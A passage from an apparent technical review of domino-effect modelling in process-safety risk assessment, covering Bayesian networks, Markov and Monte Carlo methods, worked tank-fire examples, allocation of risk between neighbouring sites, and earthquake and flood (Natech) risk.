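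In a row of five tanks where fire can spread only to the next tank, the middle tank has the highest betweenness because it lies on the shortest route for four of the six pairs of other tanks. Fireproofing it or keeping it empty would stop a fire on one side from reaching the other. Measures such as betweenness take little computing, and they are useful because only a few installations in an area tend to have a very high potential for escalation. But they only rank installations, and an analyst cannot use a rank as a probability in a QRA.

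### Bayesian networks

*Domino Effect Analysis Using Bayesian Networks* (Khakzad, Khan and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method that does give probabilities. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each unit has a table of conditional probabilities, one for each combination of states of the units that point to it. B1's table would have 0.5 for the case where A1 and A2 both burn, and zero for the other three. The table can therefore represent synergy, which a weight on a single arrow cannot.

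The tutorial applies the method to a row of five petrol tanks, T1 to T5, with a fire at T2. Each burning tank puts 40 kW/m² on its neighbours. To keep the arithmetic simple, the probability of damage is

P = 1 − 15/Q,

where Q is the heat in kW/m². This formula is only for demonstration and does not replace the probit models. It gives 0.63 for T1 and T3, which are at the first domino level. T4, at the second level, has a probability of 0.63 × 0.63, or 0.39, and T5, at the third, has 0.24.

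The network also works backwards, from a later fire to an earlier one. If a fire crew reports that T4 is burning, T3 must have caught fire first. T3's probability of fire then rises from 0.63 to 1, and T5's from 0.24 to 0.63.

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the analyst has to decide in advance which way the fire will travel. If T2 and T5 are both burning at the start, T3 and T4 are in mirror-image positions and should have the same probability. But if the arrow between them points to T4, the network gives T3 a probability of 63% and T4 74%. If it points to T3, the figures swap.

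### When the order of events is uncertain

Event trees, the branching diagrams that analysts often use in QRA, have the same weakness. In another example from the tutorial, a fire at T1 has a 0.4 probability of igniting T2 and a 0.3 probability of igniting T3. If T3 is also burning, the probability for T2 rises to 0.6, and if T2 is also burning, the probability for T3 rises to 0.5. An analyst who draws the branch for T2 first finds that the most likely sequence for losing all three tanks is T1, T2, T3, with a probability of 0.2, while one who draws the branch for T3 first gets T1, T3, T2, with a probability of 0.18.

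Working in steps avoids the choice. In the first step, there are three ways for the fire to spread:

- only T2 ignites: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- only T3 ignites: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- both ignite: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

In the second step, the fire can spread from T2 to T3, with a probability of 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14, or from T3 to T2, with a probability of 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108. (The tutorial prints 0.0108, which must be a misprint.) The chance of losing all three tanks is 0.12 + 0.14 + 0.108, or about 0.37. The most likely sequence contributes only 0.14, so a method that follows only that sequence would miss more than 60% of the chance of losing all three.

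A dynamic Bayesian network does this calculation for larger groups of tanks. Khakzad, Amyotte and colleagues (2018), in *How to address model uncertainty in the escalation of domino effects?*, apply it in five steps:

1. Calculate the heat that each tank, if it burned, would put on every other tank, and ignore values below 15 kW/m².
2. Convert the heat to a probability of damage. They use the same demonstration formula as the tutorial, and add the heat from all burning tanks first.
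3. Copy the set of tanks once for each step in the chain, with arrows running from one copy to the next. T2 can then affect T4 in one step and T4 can affect T2 in a later one, without a loop.
4. Set the number of steps. Find the tank that is furthest from the primary event by the shortest route, count the steps to it, and add one.
5. Set the first tank on fire and calculate the probabilities for each step in turn.

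Their first case study has four identical 8,000 m³ petrol tanks, a fire at T1, and no fire protection or firefighting. T2 is closer to T1 than T3 is, and T4 is too far away to catch fire from T1 directly.

| Tank | Heat from T1 | Ordinary Bayesian network | Dynamic Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 38 kW/m² | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| T3 | 22 kW/m² | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| T4 | below 15 kW/m² | 0.36 | 0.36 |

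Khakzad and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network underestimates the danger to T2 and T3 because it leaves out some sequences, such as a fire that spreads from T1 to T3, then to T4, then to T2.

However, the higher figures come from repeated exposure to T1's fire, not from these extra sequences. The model exposes a tank that has survived the fire to the same fire again in the next step, with the same probability of damage. Two separate chances of catching fire from T1 give a probability of 1 − 0.39², or 0.85, for T2 and 1 − 0.68², or 0.54, for T3. Both results match the table without any contribution from T4. If a surviving tank could fail only because T4 added more heat, the same inputs would give about 0.63 for T2 and 0.40 for T3. The ordinary network does leave something out, but much less than the published comparison suggests.

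Repeated chances of damage would make sense if each step stood for a fixed time, such as ten minutes, and the probability of damage covered only that time. In this study the steps only put events in order, so the results depend heavily on how many steps the analyst chooses. In a second case study, with six tanks and fires at two of them, the probability for one of the other tanks rises from 0.32 after two steps to 0.91 after four. Some of the increase is real, because more tanks catch fire, but Khakzad and colleagues note that all the probabilities approach 1 if the calculation runs for enough steps.

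### Following every combination

Necci uses a different method, called Markov analysis, to calculate the probability of every possible final outcome. It works as follows:

1. Find the units that the primary event could damage, then the units that those could damage, and so on until no new unit turns up.
2. List every combination of damaged and undamaged units. With n possible targets there are 2ⁿ combinations.
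3. For each combination, calculate the probability that each surviving unit fails next.
4. Multiply these probabilities to get the chance of moving from one combination to another.
5. Begin with only the primary event and work through the combinations in order of the number of damaged units. For each one, calculate the chance that the chain reaches it and stops there.

Fires and explosions need different treatment because a fire keeps heating the surviving equipment in every later step, whereas an explosion can damage it only once.

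In the published case study, methanol burns around an atmospheric tank. Another methanol tank, two pressurised LPG vessels and two tanks of toxic hydrofluoric acid are nearby. These five targets make 32 combinations. Necci compares the results with those of an earlier method that stops at the first level.

| Outcome | First level only | Full chain |
|---|---|---|
| No other unit fails | 0.182 | 0.182 |
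| Between one and four of the others fail | 0.818 | 0.051 |
| All five fail | 0.0002 | 0.767 |

The chance that the accident spreads at all is about 0.82 in both columns. Losing everything has almost no chance under the first-level method, but it is the most likely outcome when the full chain is followed. This is because a BLEVE in one of the LPG vessels has at least a 90% chance of destroying each of the other units.

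The 0.767 is probably too high, because this method also counts the first fire's chance of damaging each surviving vessel more than once. A broken acid tank adds no heat, yet the chance that the chain ends with the loss of only one particular acid tank falls from 0.112 in the first-level calculation to 0.033 in the full one. If each accident had only one chance to damage each surviving vessel, the probability of losing all five would be about 0.6. That is still thousands of times higher than the first-level result, so the main conclusion holds.

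Another simplification works in the opposite direction. The method adds the damage probabilities from different fires instead of adding their heat. If two fires each put 10 kW/m² on a 5,000 m³ tank, each has an 8% probability of damaging it, for a total of 16%. The 2009 method gives 52% for a steady 20 kW/m², the combined heat of the two fires, so adding the probabilities leaves out most of the synergistic effect.

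### Carrying earlier damage forward

The time-to-failure formulas describe a tank under constant heat. In a chain, the heat changes every time another tank catches fire or burns out. Chen and colleagues therefore use the residual time to failure, which is how much longer a unit will hold given the heat it has already absorbed.

Suppose B1 is a 5,000 m³ tank, which would last about 21 minutes at 10 kW/m² and 9.7 minutes at 20 kW/m². A2 catches fire 10 minutes after A1, when B1 has used almost half of its 21 minutes. If damage builds up in proportion to time, B1 has slightly more than half of the 9.7 minutes left and fails about 15 minutes after the first fire started. A calculation that ignored the earlier heating would put the failure at almost 20 minutes.

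The difference matters because fire crews also have limited time to act. If they respond to B1 as soon as A1 catches fire, the 2009 probit gives a 22% probability of damage for a failure at 15 minutes and 10% for one at almost 20 minutes. If the analyst ignores the earlier heating and also counts the crews' response time from A2's ignition, the result is 52%, close to the 0.5 in the opening example. Replacing that 0.5 with 0.22 lowers the chance that A1's fire reaches B1 through A2 from 0.2 to about 0.09.

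Chen, Reniers and Zhang, in *An innovative methodology for quickly modeling the spatial-temporal evolution of domino accidents*, track these changes with a series of graphs. In outline, the first graph shows which units the primary fire is heating. The calculation finds the unit that will fail soonest, advances to that moment, and draws a new graph with the extra fire and the updated heat and residual times. It repeats this until no more units will fail. The method is quick because it jumps from one failure to the next, but a single run follows only one sequence. Analysts can combine it with random simulation to cover others.

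### Random simulation

Monte Carlo simulation, which analysts also use for flying fragments, avoids listing every combination of failures. In each run, whether each exposed unit fails is set at random. Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues applied this method to domino effects in 2010, and later work extended it to higher-level ones.

More recent models cover more kinds of accident. Huang, Chen and Qin's *A simulation method for the dynamic evolution of domino accidents* (2022) includes chains that mix accident types, with synergistic effects between them. *A Monte Carlo-based modeling method for the spatial-temporal evolution process*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, combines probit models with a critical heat dose. Because a dose builds up over time, this is another way to account for earlier damage.

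Simulating rare outcomes takes many runs. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% requires the outcome to occur roughly 100 times, which takes about a million runs. Agent-based simulation, in which each installation has its own state and rules for responding to its neighbours, is also slow for a cluster with many installations.

A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move from place to place when certain conditions hold. It is well suited to modelling simultaneous events, such as two fires burning while a crew is on its way. *Risk Assessment of Industrial Domino Effects Using Stochastic Petri Nets* adds random timing, and says that faster numerical methods often oversimplify how an accident chain develops over time.

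Fire services could use such models to decide where to send crews. Zhou and Reniers used Petri nets to study several large fires burning at once, and found that crews should go where the fires are most severe instead of spreading out evenly. In a further analysis, cooling the neighbouring tanks was more important for stopping the spread.

The tutorial reaches a different result for its row of five tanks, where T2 and T3 are burning and the crews can deal with only two tanks. Fighting a fire is assumed to cut the heat it gives off to 40%, and cooling a neighbour to cut the heat it receives to 70%. Fighting both fires is then the best choice, leaving an average of 0.16 further tanks burning, compared with 1.2 if the crews cool T1 and T4 and 1.6 if they do nothing. This result depends on the assumed efficiencies, and swapping them would make cooling the better choice. Chen and colleagues also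 report that cooling a tank lowers its risk immediately, while a burning tank keeps giving off heat for some time after crews start fighting the fire.

### Computing cost

Chen and colleagues compare the main methods by how they judge damage, whether they track time, and how much computing they need.

| Method | How it judges damage | Tracks time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted graph of 2007 | Safety distances | No | Low |
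| Graph measures | Thresholds | No | Low |
| Bayesian network | Probits and thresholds | No | High for large clusters |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | Probits and thresholds | Yes | High for large clusters |
| Dynamic graph | Residual time to failure | Yes | Low |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Probits | No | High |
| Agent-based simulation | Probits | Yes | High |

The dynamic graph looks best in this comparison, but Chen and Reniers helped to develop it, and it needs little computation partly because it follows one sequence at a time.

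The amount of computation rises so fast because each added unit doubles the number of combinations. Five targets have 32 combinations, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. A Bayesian network avoids listing every combination for the whole cluster, but the table for a single tank still doubles in size with each neighbour that could heat it.

The tutorial suggests a shortcut called noisy-OR, which needs only one probability for each neighbour. It treats each burning neighbour as a separate chance of damage. For two neighbours that each put 40 kW/m² on a tank, this gives

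1 − (1 − 0.625)² = 0.859,

compared with 0.813 when the analyst adds the heat first.

The tutorial calls this good agreement, but the agreement holds only for strong fires. With 20 kW/m² from each neighbour, the shortcut gives 0.44, while adding the heat gives 0.63. With 10 kW/m² from each, as for B1, the shortcut gives 0 instead of 0.25. It therefore fails in exactly the cases where comparing pairs fails. The tutorial recommends testing the shortcut on larger and more complex cases before anyone relies on it.

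Machine learning could also reduce the computing time by providing a surrogate model, a fast formula or program fitted to the results of a slow simulation. Amin and colleagues published one in 2024 that gives the time to failure of a single tank. A surrogate for a whole cluster would be harder to build, because the heat on each tank depends on which others are burning and for how long. It would also reproduce any errors in the simulation, such as repeated chances of damage.

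*An event-driven probabilistic methodology for modeling the spatial-temporal evolution* applies another machine-learning technique, temporal-difference learning, to accident chains that natural hazards start in chemical parks. The program updates its estimate for each state using its estimate for the next, so it can learn before a simulated chain has finished.

### Testing the models

Researchers usually test these models by comparing one with another. Khakzad and colleagues checked their four-tank results against a second Bayesian network of their own, and the two agreed closely (0.85 and 0.86 for T2, 0.54 and 0.59 for T3). But the second network also gives T2 and T3 another chance of catching fire from T1, so the agreement does not show that either is right. Necci compared his results with an earlier model that stops at the first level. The comparison shows how much the later levels matter,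 but not whether the new figures are accurate.

Real accidents would be a better test, but there are few of them, and they happened at very different plants. Khakzad and colleagues say they therefore cannot use standard statistical methods to learn the network's structure from data. To test the timing as well, researchers would need to know when each tank caught fire and how much heat it had received, and accident databases seldom record either.

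In Necci's case study, at least 94% of the accidents that spread go beyond the first level, compared with only about 15% in the worldwide survey of 330 domino accidents. The comparison is rough, because the case study describes a crowded site with two LPG vessels, which should have longer chains than average, and accident records may leave out the later steps. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that models like this one may overestimate how far chains run.

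## Why assessing each site alone understates the risk of the cluster

Leaving accident chains out of a risk assessment gives a wrong answer, and the size of the error depends on the measure of risk. Models that include the chains may exaggerate how far they run.

Suppose sites A and B each have one possible accident, which happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10 people. Separate assessments of the two sites add up to 0.002 expected deaths a year. Twenty deaths would take two unrelated accidents, and the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 100 million. Now suppose one accident in ten spreads to the other site and kills the 10 people there.

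| | Separate assessments, added | With spread between the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.002 | 0.0022 |
| Accidents that kill at least 10 | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| Accidents that kill 20 | practically never | 1 in 50,000 years |

Expected deaths rise by only 10%. The frequency of accidents with at least 10 deaths stays the same, because spreading makes some accidents worse without starting new ones. But 20 deaths are now 2,000 times as likely as when they required a coincidence. An authority that looked only at expected deaths would miss nearly all of the change and could reasonably conclude that domino effects hardly matter here.

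The average number of deaths a year can also rise a great deal, but only if frequent small accidents at one site can damage equipment at another that rarely fails by itself but would kill many people. Suppose A is a petrol depot that has a fire once in 1,000 years, killing one person. B stores ammonia in a tank that fails by itself once in a million years and would kill 500. If one in a hundred of A's fires breaks the tank, A causes an ammonia release once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the tank would fail by itself. Alone, A would cause an average of 0.001 deaths a year and B 0.0005. The interaction adds 0.005, more than three times their combined total.

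### What a site's own assessment leaves out

A site's quantitative risk assessment starts from a list of possible releases and their frequencies. For a pressurised storage vessel, *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment* (Uijt de Haag and Ale, 2005) lists two large releases, one of the whole contents at once and one of the whole contents over ten minutes, each with a frequency of once in 2 million years. The manual, which dates from 1999 and is known to engineers as the Purple Book, gives the same frequencies whether the vessel is in an empty field or beside a neighbour's petrol tanks. It classes domino effects as specific to a site's layout, so the analyst has to add them.

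To add them, B's analyst needs to know which accidents at A could reach B and how often they happen. Article 9 doesn't require operators outside an identified domino group to exchange this information. Even where the information exists, analysts often don't use it. *Quantitative Assessment of Domino Effect in an Extended Industrial Area* (Antonioni, Spadoni and colleagues, 2008) observes that domino scenarios usually get little attention in safety reports and QRAs. Necci attributes this to the scenarios' complexity and very low probability. Most analysts use some form of bow-tie diagram, which traces the causes and consequences of a single release. *Quantitative Assessment of Domino Effect in the Framework of Land-Use Planning* (Antonioni, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2012) finds that such methods usually fail to capture escalation.

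Analysts exclude small accidents early in a site's assessment. Under the Purple Book, they include a release only if it is expected at least once in 100 million years and could be lethal outside the site boundary, meaning at least a 1% chance of death there. A small fire in the middle of a site fails the second test. It can still heat a larger tank next to it, and the effects of that tank's explosion can cross the boundary.

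The manual's method for choosing which installations to study has a similar effect. It scores each installation for the hazard it creates at points along the site boundary. Unless an installation matters for the nearest homes, it enters the QRA only if its score at some point exceeds 1 and is more than half the highest score there. An installation that scores well below the worst one on its site can therefore be left out, even if it is the most likely to trigger an accident at the worst one. The competent authority can add it back if it has a reason to.

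The frequency limit of 1 in 100 million years would not remove the 20-death accident in the example, but it matters more in a large cluster, which has many rare combinations of failures. If a hundred different combinations each have a frequency of 1 in 200 million years, an analyst who checks them one by one removes them all, even though their combined frequency is 1 in 2 million years, fifty times the limit.

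Separate assessments also don't show what happens when both sites have accidents at once. An escape route away from A may lead towards B. A bund, the walled basin that catches spills around a group of tanks, may hold the contents of one tank but not two, and Uijt de Haag and Ale warn that it can then overflow.

Finally, both assessments may rely on the same fire crew. Under the 2009 method for heat damage, A's assessment assumes a 90% chance that the crew will protect A's tanks within 20 minutes, and B's assumes the same for B's tanks. If both sites burn, the same crew and pumps have to protect both sets of tanks, so a plan that would work for one site alone may fail. Necci adds that the accident may cut off water, power and communications, that safety staff may be caught up in it or looking for shelter, and that foam systems and containment dikes may not work properly.

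### Adding domino effects to a QRA

Cozzani, Gubinelli and colleagues (2005), in *The assessment of risk caused by domino effect in quantitative area risk analysis*, set out a procedure for including domino effects in the QRA of a whole industrial area. It builds on the ordinary QRA and runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the primary accidents and their frequencies from the ordinary QRA.
2. For each one, identify the escalation vector and calculate its strength at the surrounding equipment.
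3. Pick out the equipment it could credibly damage, and calculate each target's probability of damage.
4. Decide what each damaged target would release, and calculate the consequences.
5. List the combinations of targets that could fail, and calculate the probability of each combination.
6. Multiply each probability by the frequency of the primary event.
7. Combine the consequences of all the accidents in each combination, and add the results to individual risk, societal risk and expected deaths per year.

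The fifth step takes the most work, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra target. If the targets fail independently once the primary event has happened, the probability of a combination is

the product of P(i) for the targets that fail × the product of (1 − P(j)) for those that survive.

In *Il contributo dell'effetto domino al rischio industriale*, Cozzani, Franchi and colleagues also correct the primary event's own frequency. They multiply it by (1 − P), where P is the probability that the accident spreads, to get how often it happens without spreading. In the two-site example, each accident happens without spreading once in about 11,000 years. An analyst who forgets this correction counts some accidents twice, by themselves and as the start of a chain, and gets 0.0024 expected deaths a year instead of 0.0022.

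The hydrogen pipeline and ten ammonia tanks that Landucci and colleagues studied in 2012 show how the combinations work. A jet fire from the pipeline has a 17.6% probability of breaking the first tank and a 4.55% probability of breaking the second. The table leaves out the third tank (0.06%) and the fourth (about 1 in a million) because their probabilities are so low. The middle column uses the formula above, and the last column assumes that a single crew protects both tanks at the same time.

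| Outcome | Tanks fail independently | One response time for both tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tank fails | 78.7% | 82.4% |
| Only the first fails | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| Only the second fails | 3.7% | 0% |
| Both fail | 0.8% | 4.6% |

The columns differ because the response time is the only random quantity in the 2009 method. According to the paper, the first tank would hold for about 16 minutes and the second for about 25. If the crew needs more than 25 minutes, both tanks fail, and the second can't fail without the first. The chance of losing both is nearly six times the result of multiplying their separate chances. Multiplying is right only if each tank has its own crew and the two crews' delays are unrelated. At a real fire, the chance probably lies between the columns, and the usual calculation gives the lower estimate for large accidents.

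Landucci and colleagues multiply the probabilities, and their list of combinations also has two small errors. It double-counts the cases where the first two tanks both fail, which are listed separately but also included in the single-failure probabilities of 17.6% and 4.55%. It also omits the cases where the third tank fails with either of the first two, although both combinations are above the paper's own cut-off of 1 in 100,000. Neither error changes the result much.

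The cut-off itself can understate the risk even more. Suppose a fire threatens ten tanks, each with an independent 1% probability of failing. The probability that only a particular set of three fails is about 1 in a million, so the cut-off removes that combination. But there are 120 such combinations, and the chance that exactly three tanks fail is about 1 in 9,000. A safer rule would apply the cut-off to the total probability for each number of failures instead of to each combination.

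Landucci and colleagues estimate the consequences of a combination of accidents by adding up the probabilities of death from each one, with a maximum of 1. They call this simplification acceptable and not over-conservative. For toxic gases, it can underestimate the risk. Suppose two clouds of the same gas would each give a person a 1% chance of death, but they overlap and double the concentration. For some gases, the probit rises with the logarithm of the squared concentration, so doubling the concentration adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the probit. The chance of death is then about 17%, whereas adding the two probabilities gives 2%.

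In *Quantitative assessment of domino scenarios by a GIS-based software tool*, Cozzani, Antonioni and Spadoni (2006) connected the domino assessment procedure to a digital map of the plant, so that the software finds possible targets automatically. They report that including domino effects then takes only limited extra effort compared with an ordinary QRA. For neighbouring companies, it is harder to get both layouts onto the same map.

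### How much risk domino effects added in published studies

Cozzani, Franchi and colleagues studied part of an Italian industrial area where a refinery had a farm of atmospheric tanks and an LPG depot with pressurised vessels. They calculated the risk without domino effects and then with them, using two sets of escalation thresholds and, separately, probit models.

| Method | Heat threshold | Blast threshold | Frequency of accidents with up to 8,000 deaths |
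|---|---|---|---|
| No domino effects | – | – | 1 in 560,000 years |
| High thresholds | 37.5 kW/m² | 70 kPa | 1 in 50,000 years |
| Low thresholds | 12.5 kW/m² | 15 kPa | 1 in 25,000 years |

The frequency rises about elevenfold with the high thresholds and twenty-two-fold with the low ones, a difference that comes entirely from the choice of threshold. The probit models give a smaller increase, which Cozzani, Franchi and colleagues consider more accurate.

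Including domino effects also changed the map of individual risk. The zones of highest risk, which had ended at the edge of the LPG depot, now reached well beyond the plant. The chains were all within a single refinery, but a neighbour inside the enlarged zone would have been at much greater risk than an assessment without domino effects showed.

Blast alone can have an effect of similar size. In their case studies of overpressure, Cozzani and Salzano found that domino effects could raise individual risk by up to an order of magnitude.

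In the ammonia study, domino effects added little risk close to the pipeline, where the contour for an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year hardly moved. Farther out, the contour for 1 in a million grew, and the 300-metre contour for 1 in 10 million appeared only when domino effects were included. A regulator who checked only the highest-risk contour would see almost no effect from escalation.

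That study probably overstates the increase, because it covers only one leak position and direction, with the flame pointing at the tanks. Its text and table also identify different leaks as the source of the dangerous flame. One leak is expected once in 30,000 years and the other about once in 4,500 years, so the added risk is uncertain by a factor of nearly seven, even without any uncertainty about the tanks.

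The 2008 study by Antonioni and colleagues covered the whole industrial area of Ravenna, on Italy's Adriatic coast, rather than selected parts of a plant. It updated the area's individual risk maps and societal risk curves to include domino effects. In *Application of Domino Effect Quantitative Risk Assessment to an Extended Industrial Area*, Antonioni, Spadoni and Cozzani (2009) conclude that calculating domino risk is essential for finding critical equipment and deciding where to put preventive and protective measures. These decisions are less sensitive to errors than the estimate of total risk. If every damage probability is double its true value, the total is wrong, but the ranking of the most dangerous tanks may well be right.

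Valerio Cozzani co-authored all these studies, and they use many of the same models and much of the same software, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate research groups would be. Researchers also tend to choose places where escalation looks likely. The tenfold increases show what can happen in a crowded area with large pressurised vessels, but the increase for a typical pair of neighbouring sites is probably much smaller.

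For a pair of ordinary petrol tanks, the increase in risk is modest. The Purple Book gives each such tank a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of losing all its contents. If every such loss caused a fire that exposed a neighbouring 5,000 m³ tank to 15 kW/m² of heat radiation, that tank would have a 29% chance of damage each time, so its failure frequency would rise by 29%. Many spills don't ignite, so the real increase would be smaller. *Quantitative assessment of domino and NaTech scenarios in complex industrial areas* (Cozzani, Antonioni and colleagues, 2014) argues for special methods in clusters and complex industrial areas.

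### Do generic failure frequencies already include domino effects?

Analysts take generic failure frequencies partly from records of past vessel failures. Some of those vessels may have failed because something next to them was on fire. If so, the generic frequencies already include domino failures, and an analyst who adds a separate domino term counts them twice.

*Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module I* (2020), the calculation rules of the Dutch national public health institute (RIVM), excludes both external damage and internal domino effects from its standard frequencies. An analyst who adds a domino term under these rules therefore counts nothing twice.

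But under the same rules, analysts model an internal domino effect explicitly only if the failure of one installation clearly leads to the failure of another. Most internal domino effects are therefore neither included in the standard frequencies nor modelled separately. The rules give the example of two LPG tanks so close together that if one burst, it would probably destroy the other. The analyst assumes that the contents of the larger tank escape, whichever bursts first. If the tanks hold 20 and 50 tonnes, the calculation uses 50 tonnes, although 70 would escape if both burst. RIVM has since revised its treatment of this case.

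It is harder to tell whether the underlying data exclude domino failures. Uijt de Haag and Ale trace the figure for pressurised vessels to the 1981 Dutch study of six installations near Rotterdam. That study took the figure from older collections of vessel failures. It left domino effects out of its scenarios, but this doesn't show that anyone removed domino failures from the records. The Purple Book lists corrosion, fatigue from vibration, operating errors and external impacts as the causes its vessel frequencies exclude. Fire at a neighbouring tank is not on the list, unless "external impacts" covers it.

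There are no failure counts for atmospheric tanks. Experts judged that such a tank is ten times as likely to fail completely as a pressurised storage vessel, and nobody can say how much of that estimate reflects domino effects. Some figures are even less certain. Uijt de Haag and Ale note that the reasoning behind the value for one type of road tanker leak is unknown.

The possible error from double-counting domino failures is easier to estimate. The Purple Book puts the total frequency of a pressurised vessel losing all its contents at 1 in a million a year. In the ammonia study, even the rarer of the two possible leaks adds about 5.8 in a million for the first tank, bringing the total to 6.8. If domino failures already made up a tenth of the generic frequency, the correct total would be 6.7, so the result would be less than 2% too high. If only one leak in ten pointed at the tank, the error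 would be about 7%. For a vessel with no neighbours, the generic figure would be about 11% too high even without an added domino term.

A generic failure frequency is an average over many vessels, some crowded and some isolated. If it includes domino failures, it overstates the risk of isolated vessels and understates that of crowded ones, which make up most of a cluster.

Even an accurate frequency for each site doesn't show how often both fail together, which is a better reason why the objection doesn't justify assessing the sites separately. In the two-site example, suppose each site's 1 in 10,000 already includes the accidents that reach it from the other. Each site then starts slightly fewer accidents itself, one in 11,000 years, and expected deaths come to exactly 0.002 a year, so the objection is right about the average. But one accident in ten still spreads, so 20 people die together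 once in 55,000 years instead of once in 50,000.

The basic method also has errors much larger than a few per cent. RIVM once had several consultancies assess the same risks with the standard Dutch method. According to RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2009), their risk contours could differ by hundreds of metres, depending on the consultant's interpretation and software. The Netherlands then prescribed a single program and manual for these calculations. Uniform rules make it possible to compare sites. They may also help explain why RIVM limits domino modelling to clear cases, since such modelling leaves so much to the analyst's judgement.

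### Dividing a risk limit among the sites

Suppose an authority wants to keep a cluster below a total of 0.002 expected deaths a year and limits each of its two sites to 0.001. In the first example, both sites meet their limits according to their own assessments, but the cluster exceeds the total by 10%. The authority could allow for this by reserving a tenth of the total for interactions between the sites. In the example of the petrol depot and the ammonia store, it would have to reserve about 77%.

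A limit on large accidents is even harder to divide between sites. If the authority allows an accident with 20 deaths once in 100,000 years, each site's own assessment shows no accident that large, so both sites comply however the authority divides the limit, even though together they would have such accidents at twice the allowed frequency.

The authority therefore has to decide which site's risk figure should include the interaction. The table shows the expected deaths per year that different rules would assign to the petrol depot, where the fire starts, and to the ammonia store, which the fire reaches.

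| Rule | Petrol depot | Ammonia store | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own accidents only | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Source pays for the interaction | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0065 |
| Receiver pays for the interaction | 0.001 | 0.0055 | 0.0065 |
| Each pays half | 0.0035 | 0.003 | 0.0065 |
| Each pays in full | 0.006 | 0.0055 | 0.0115 |

The actual total is 0.0065. The first rule leaves most of it out, and the last counts the interaction twice. Operators can easily end up using the last rule by accident. Article 9 requires each operator in a domino group to take account of the overall hazard, so two operators could both include the same chain. That does no harm if each is looking for ways to prevent it, but the authority must not add up their figures.

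In the Netherlands, RIVM requires a company to include releases with causes outside its site in its risk assessment. The company has no direct influence over these causes, but they make its installations more likely to fail. RIVM gives the examples of a crashing aircraft, a broken wind turbine blade and a high-pressure gas pipeline. For aircraft, the analyst adds the local crash risk to the vessel's failure frequency if the crash risk is significant in comparison. For wind turbines, the analyst checks whether the site lies within the furthest distance a broken part could fly. RIVM's examples don't include a neighbouring chemical company, but a fire at one fits the wording of the requirement.

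Assigning the interaction risk to the receiver is practical, because the ammonia store's operator knows the tank, its contents and the people around it, and can fireproof the tank. However, the store may then exceed its limit because the depot next door has added a tank. Assigning the risk to the source makes the company that controls how often fires start responsible for it. But the depot's figure then depends on what its neighbour stores, and would rise if the store replaced a harmless liquid with ammonia. Splitting the risk equally avoids choosing between the two sites, and matches what the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing joint costs, gives for two parties. An equal split does not reflect which site could reduce the risk more cheaply.

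If three sites stand in a row and a fire at A can reach C only through B, B may matter most, because it could break the chain by fireproofing one tank. But neither of the simple rules counts deaths at C against B. Holding the source responsible counts them against A, which may never have assessed C, and holding the receiver responsible counts them against C itself. To give B a reason to act, the authority would have to hold each site responsible for everything that follows from the failure of its own equipment, including failures that started elsewhere.

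## Earthquakes, floods and shared utilities: several sites failing from one cause

An earthquake or flood can cause accidents at two neighbouring sites on the same day without either accident triggering the other. An analyst who treats such a common-cause event as a chain will look for an escalation vector that doesn't exist.

The arithmetic is different too. Suppose two sites each have an accident once in 10,000 years, and each accident kills 10 people. One in ten of each site's accidents comes from a flood that strikes both at once. The last column repeats the earlier example, in which one accident in ten spreads.

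| | Independent sites | Shared cause | Spread between the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0022 |
| Accidents that kill at least 10 | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,300 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| Accidents that kill 20 | 1 in 100 million years | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 50,000 years |

The shared flood doesn't change the average number of deaths, because each site's 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident already includes accidents caused by the flood. It makes some of the accidents happen together, so 20 deaths at once are 1,000 times as likely as they would be by chance. Escalation from one site to another makes accidents happen together too, but it raises the average.

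A shared cause can affect many sites at once. If ten such sites stand on the same river and the flood strikes them all, 100 people die once in 100,000 years. A fire would have to spread from site to site to kill as many people.

The average stays the same only if each site's own figure includes the flood. Analysts often leave such events out, according to Necci, and adding them raises both the average and the estimated frequency of large accidents. Simultaneous accidents can also kill more people than the same accidents would on separate days, because the sites need the same fire crews and hospital beds at once.

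### How analysts calculate Natech risk

In 2007, Antonioni and colleagues published a method for adding earthquakes to a quantitative risk assessment, and they later extended it to floods. As Necci describes it, the analyst works through six steps:

1. Choose several levels of severity for the natural hazard and find the yearly frequency of each.
2. Pick out the critical equipment. Vessels of liquefied gas rank highest, and large atmospheric tanks and long pipelines also matter.
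3. Decide what each unit would release. The method for earthquakes has two levels of damage: a limited one, such as a broken connection, and an extensive one that releases the whole contents rapidly.
4. Find the probability of damage to each unit at each level of severity.
5. List the combinations of units that could fail together and calculate the probability of each.
6. Combine the consequences of the releases, multiply by the frequency of the hazard, and add the results to individual and societal risk.

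The usual measure of an earthquake's severity is peak ground acceleration, the ground's strongest acceleration during the shaking, given as a fraction of gravity (g). Public authorities publish maps of it, which might show the acceleration that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years on average.

The fourth step uses a fragility curve, which gives the probability of damage for each intensity of the hazard. The usual form is

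probability of damage = Φ((ln A − ln m) / σ),

where A is the peak ground acceleration, m is the acceleration that damages half of all such units, and σ describes how much the units vary in strength. This is equivalent to a probit model. For atmospheric tanks anchored to their foundations, Necci gives

Y = −2.43 + 1.54 ln(A).

The formula gives sensible results only if A is expressed as a percentage of g. The printed values for unanchored tanks are −8.833 and 1.25, which would mean the tanks almost never fail. The −8.833 is probably a misprint for −0.833, and the table uses −0.833.

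| Peak ground acceleration | Anchored tank | Unanchored tank |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of g | 0.2% | 2% |
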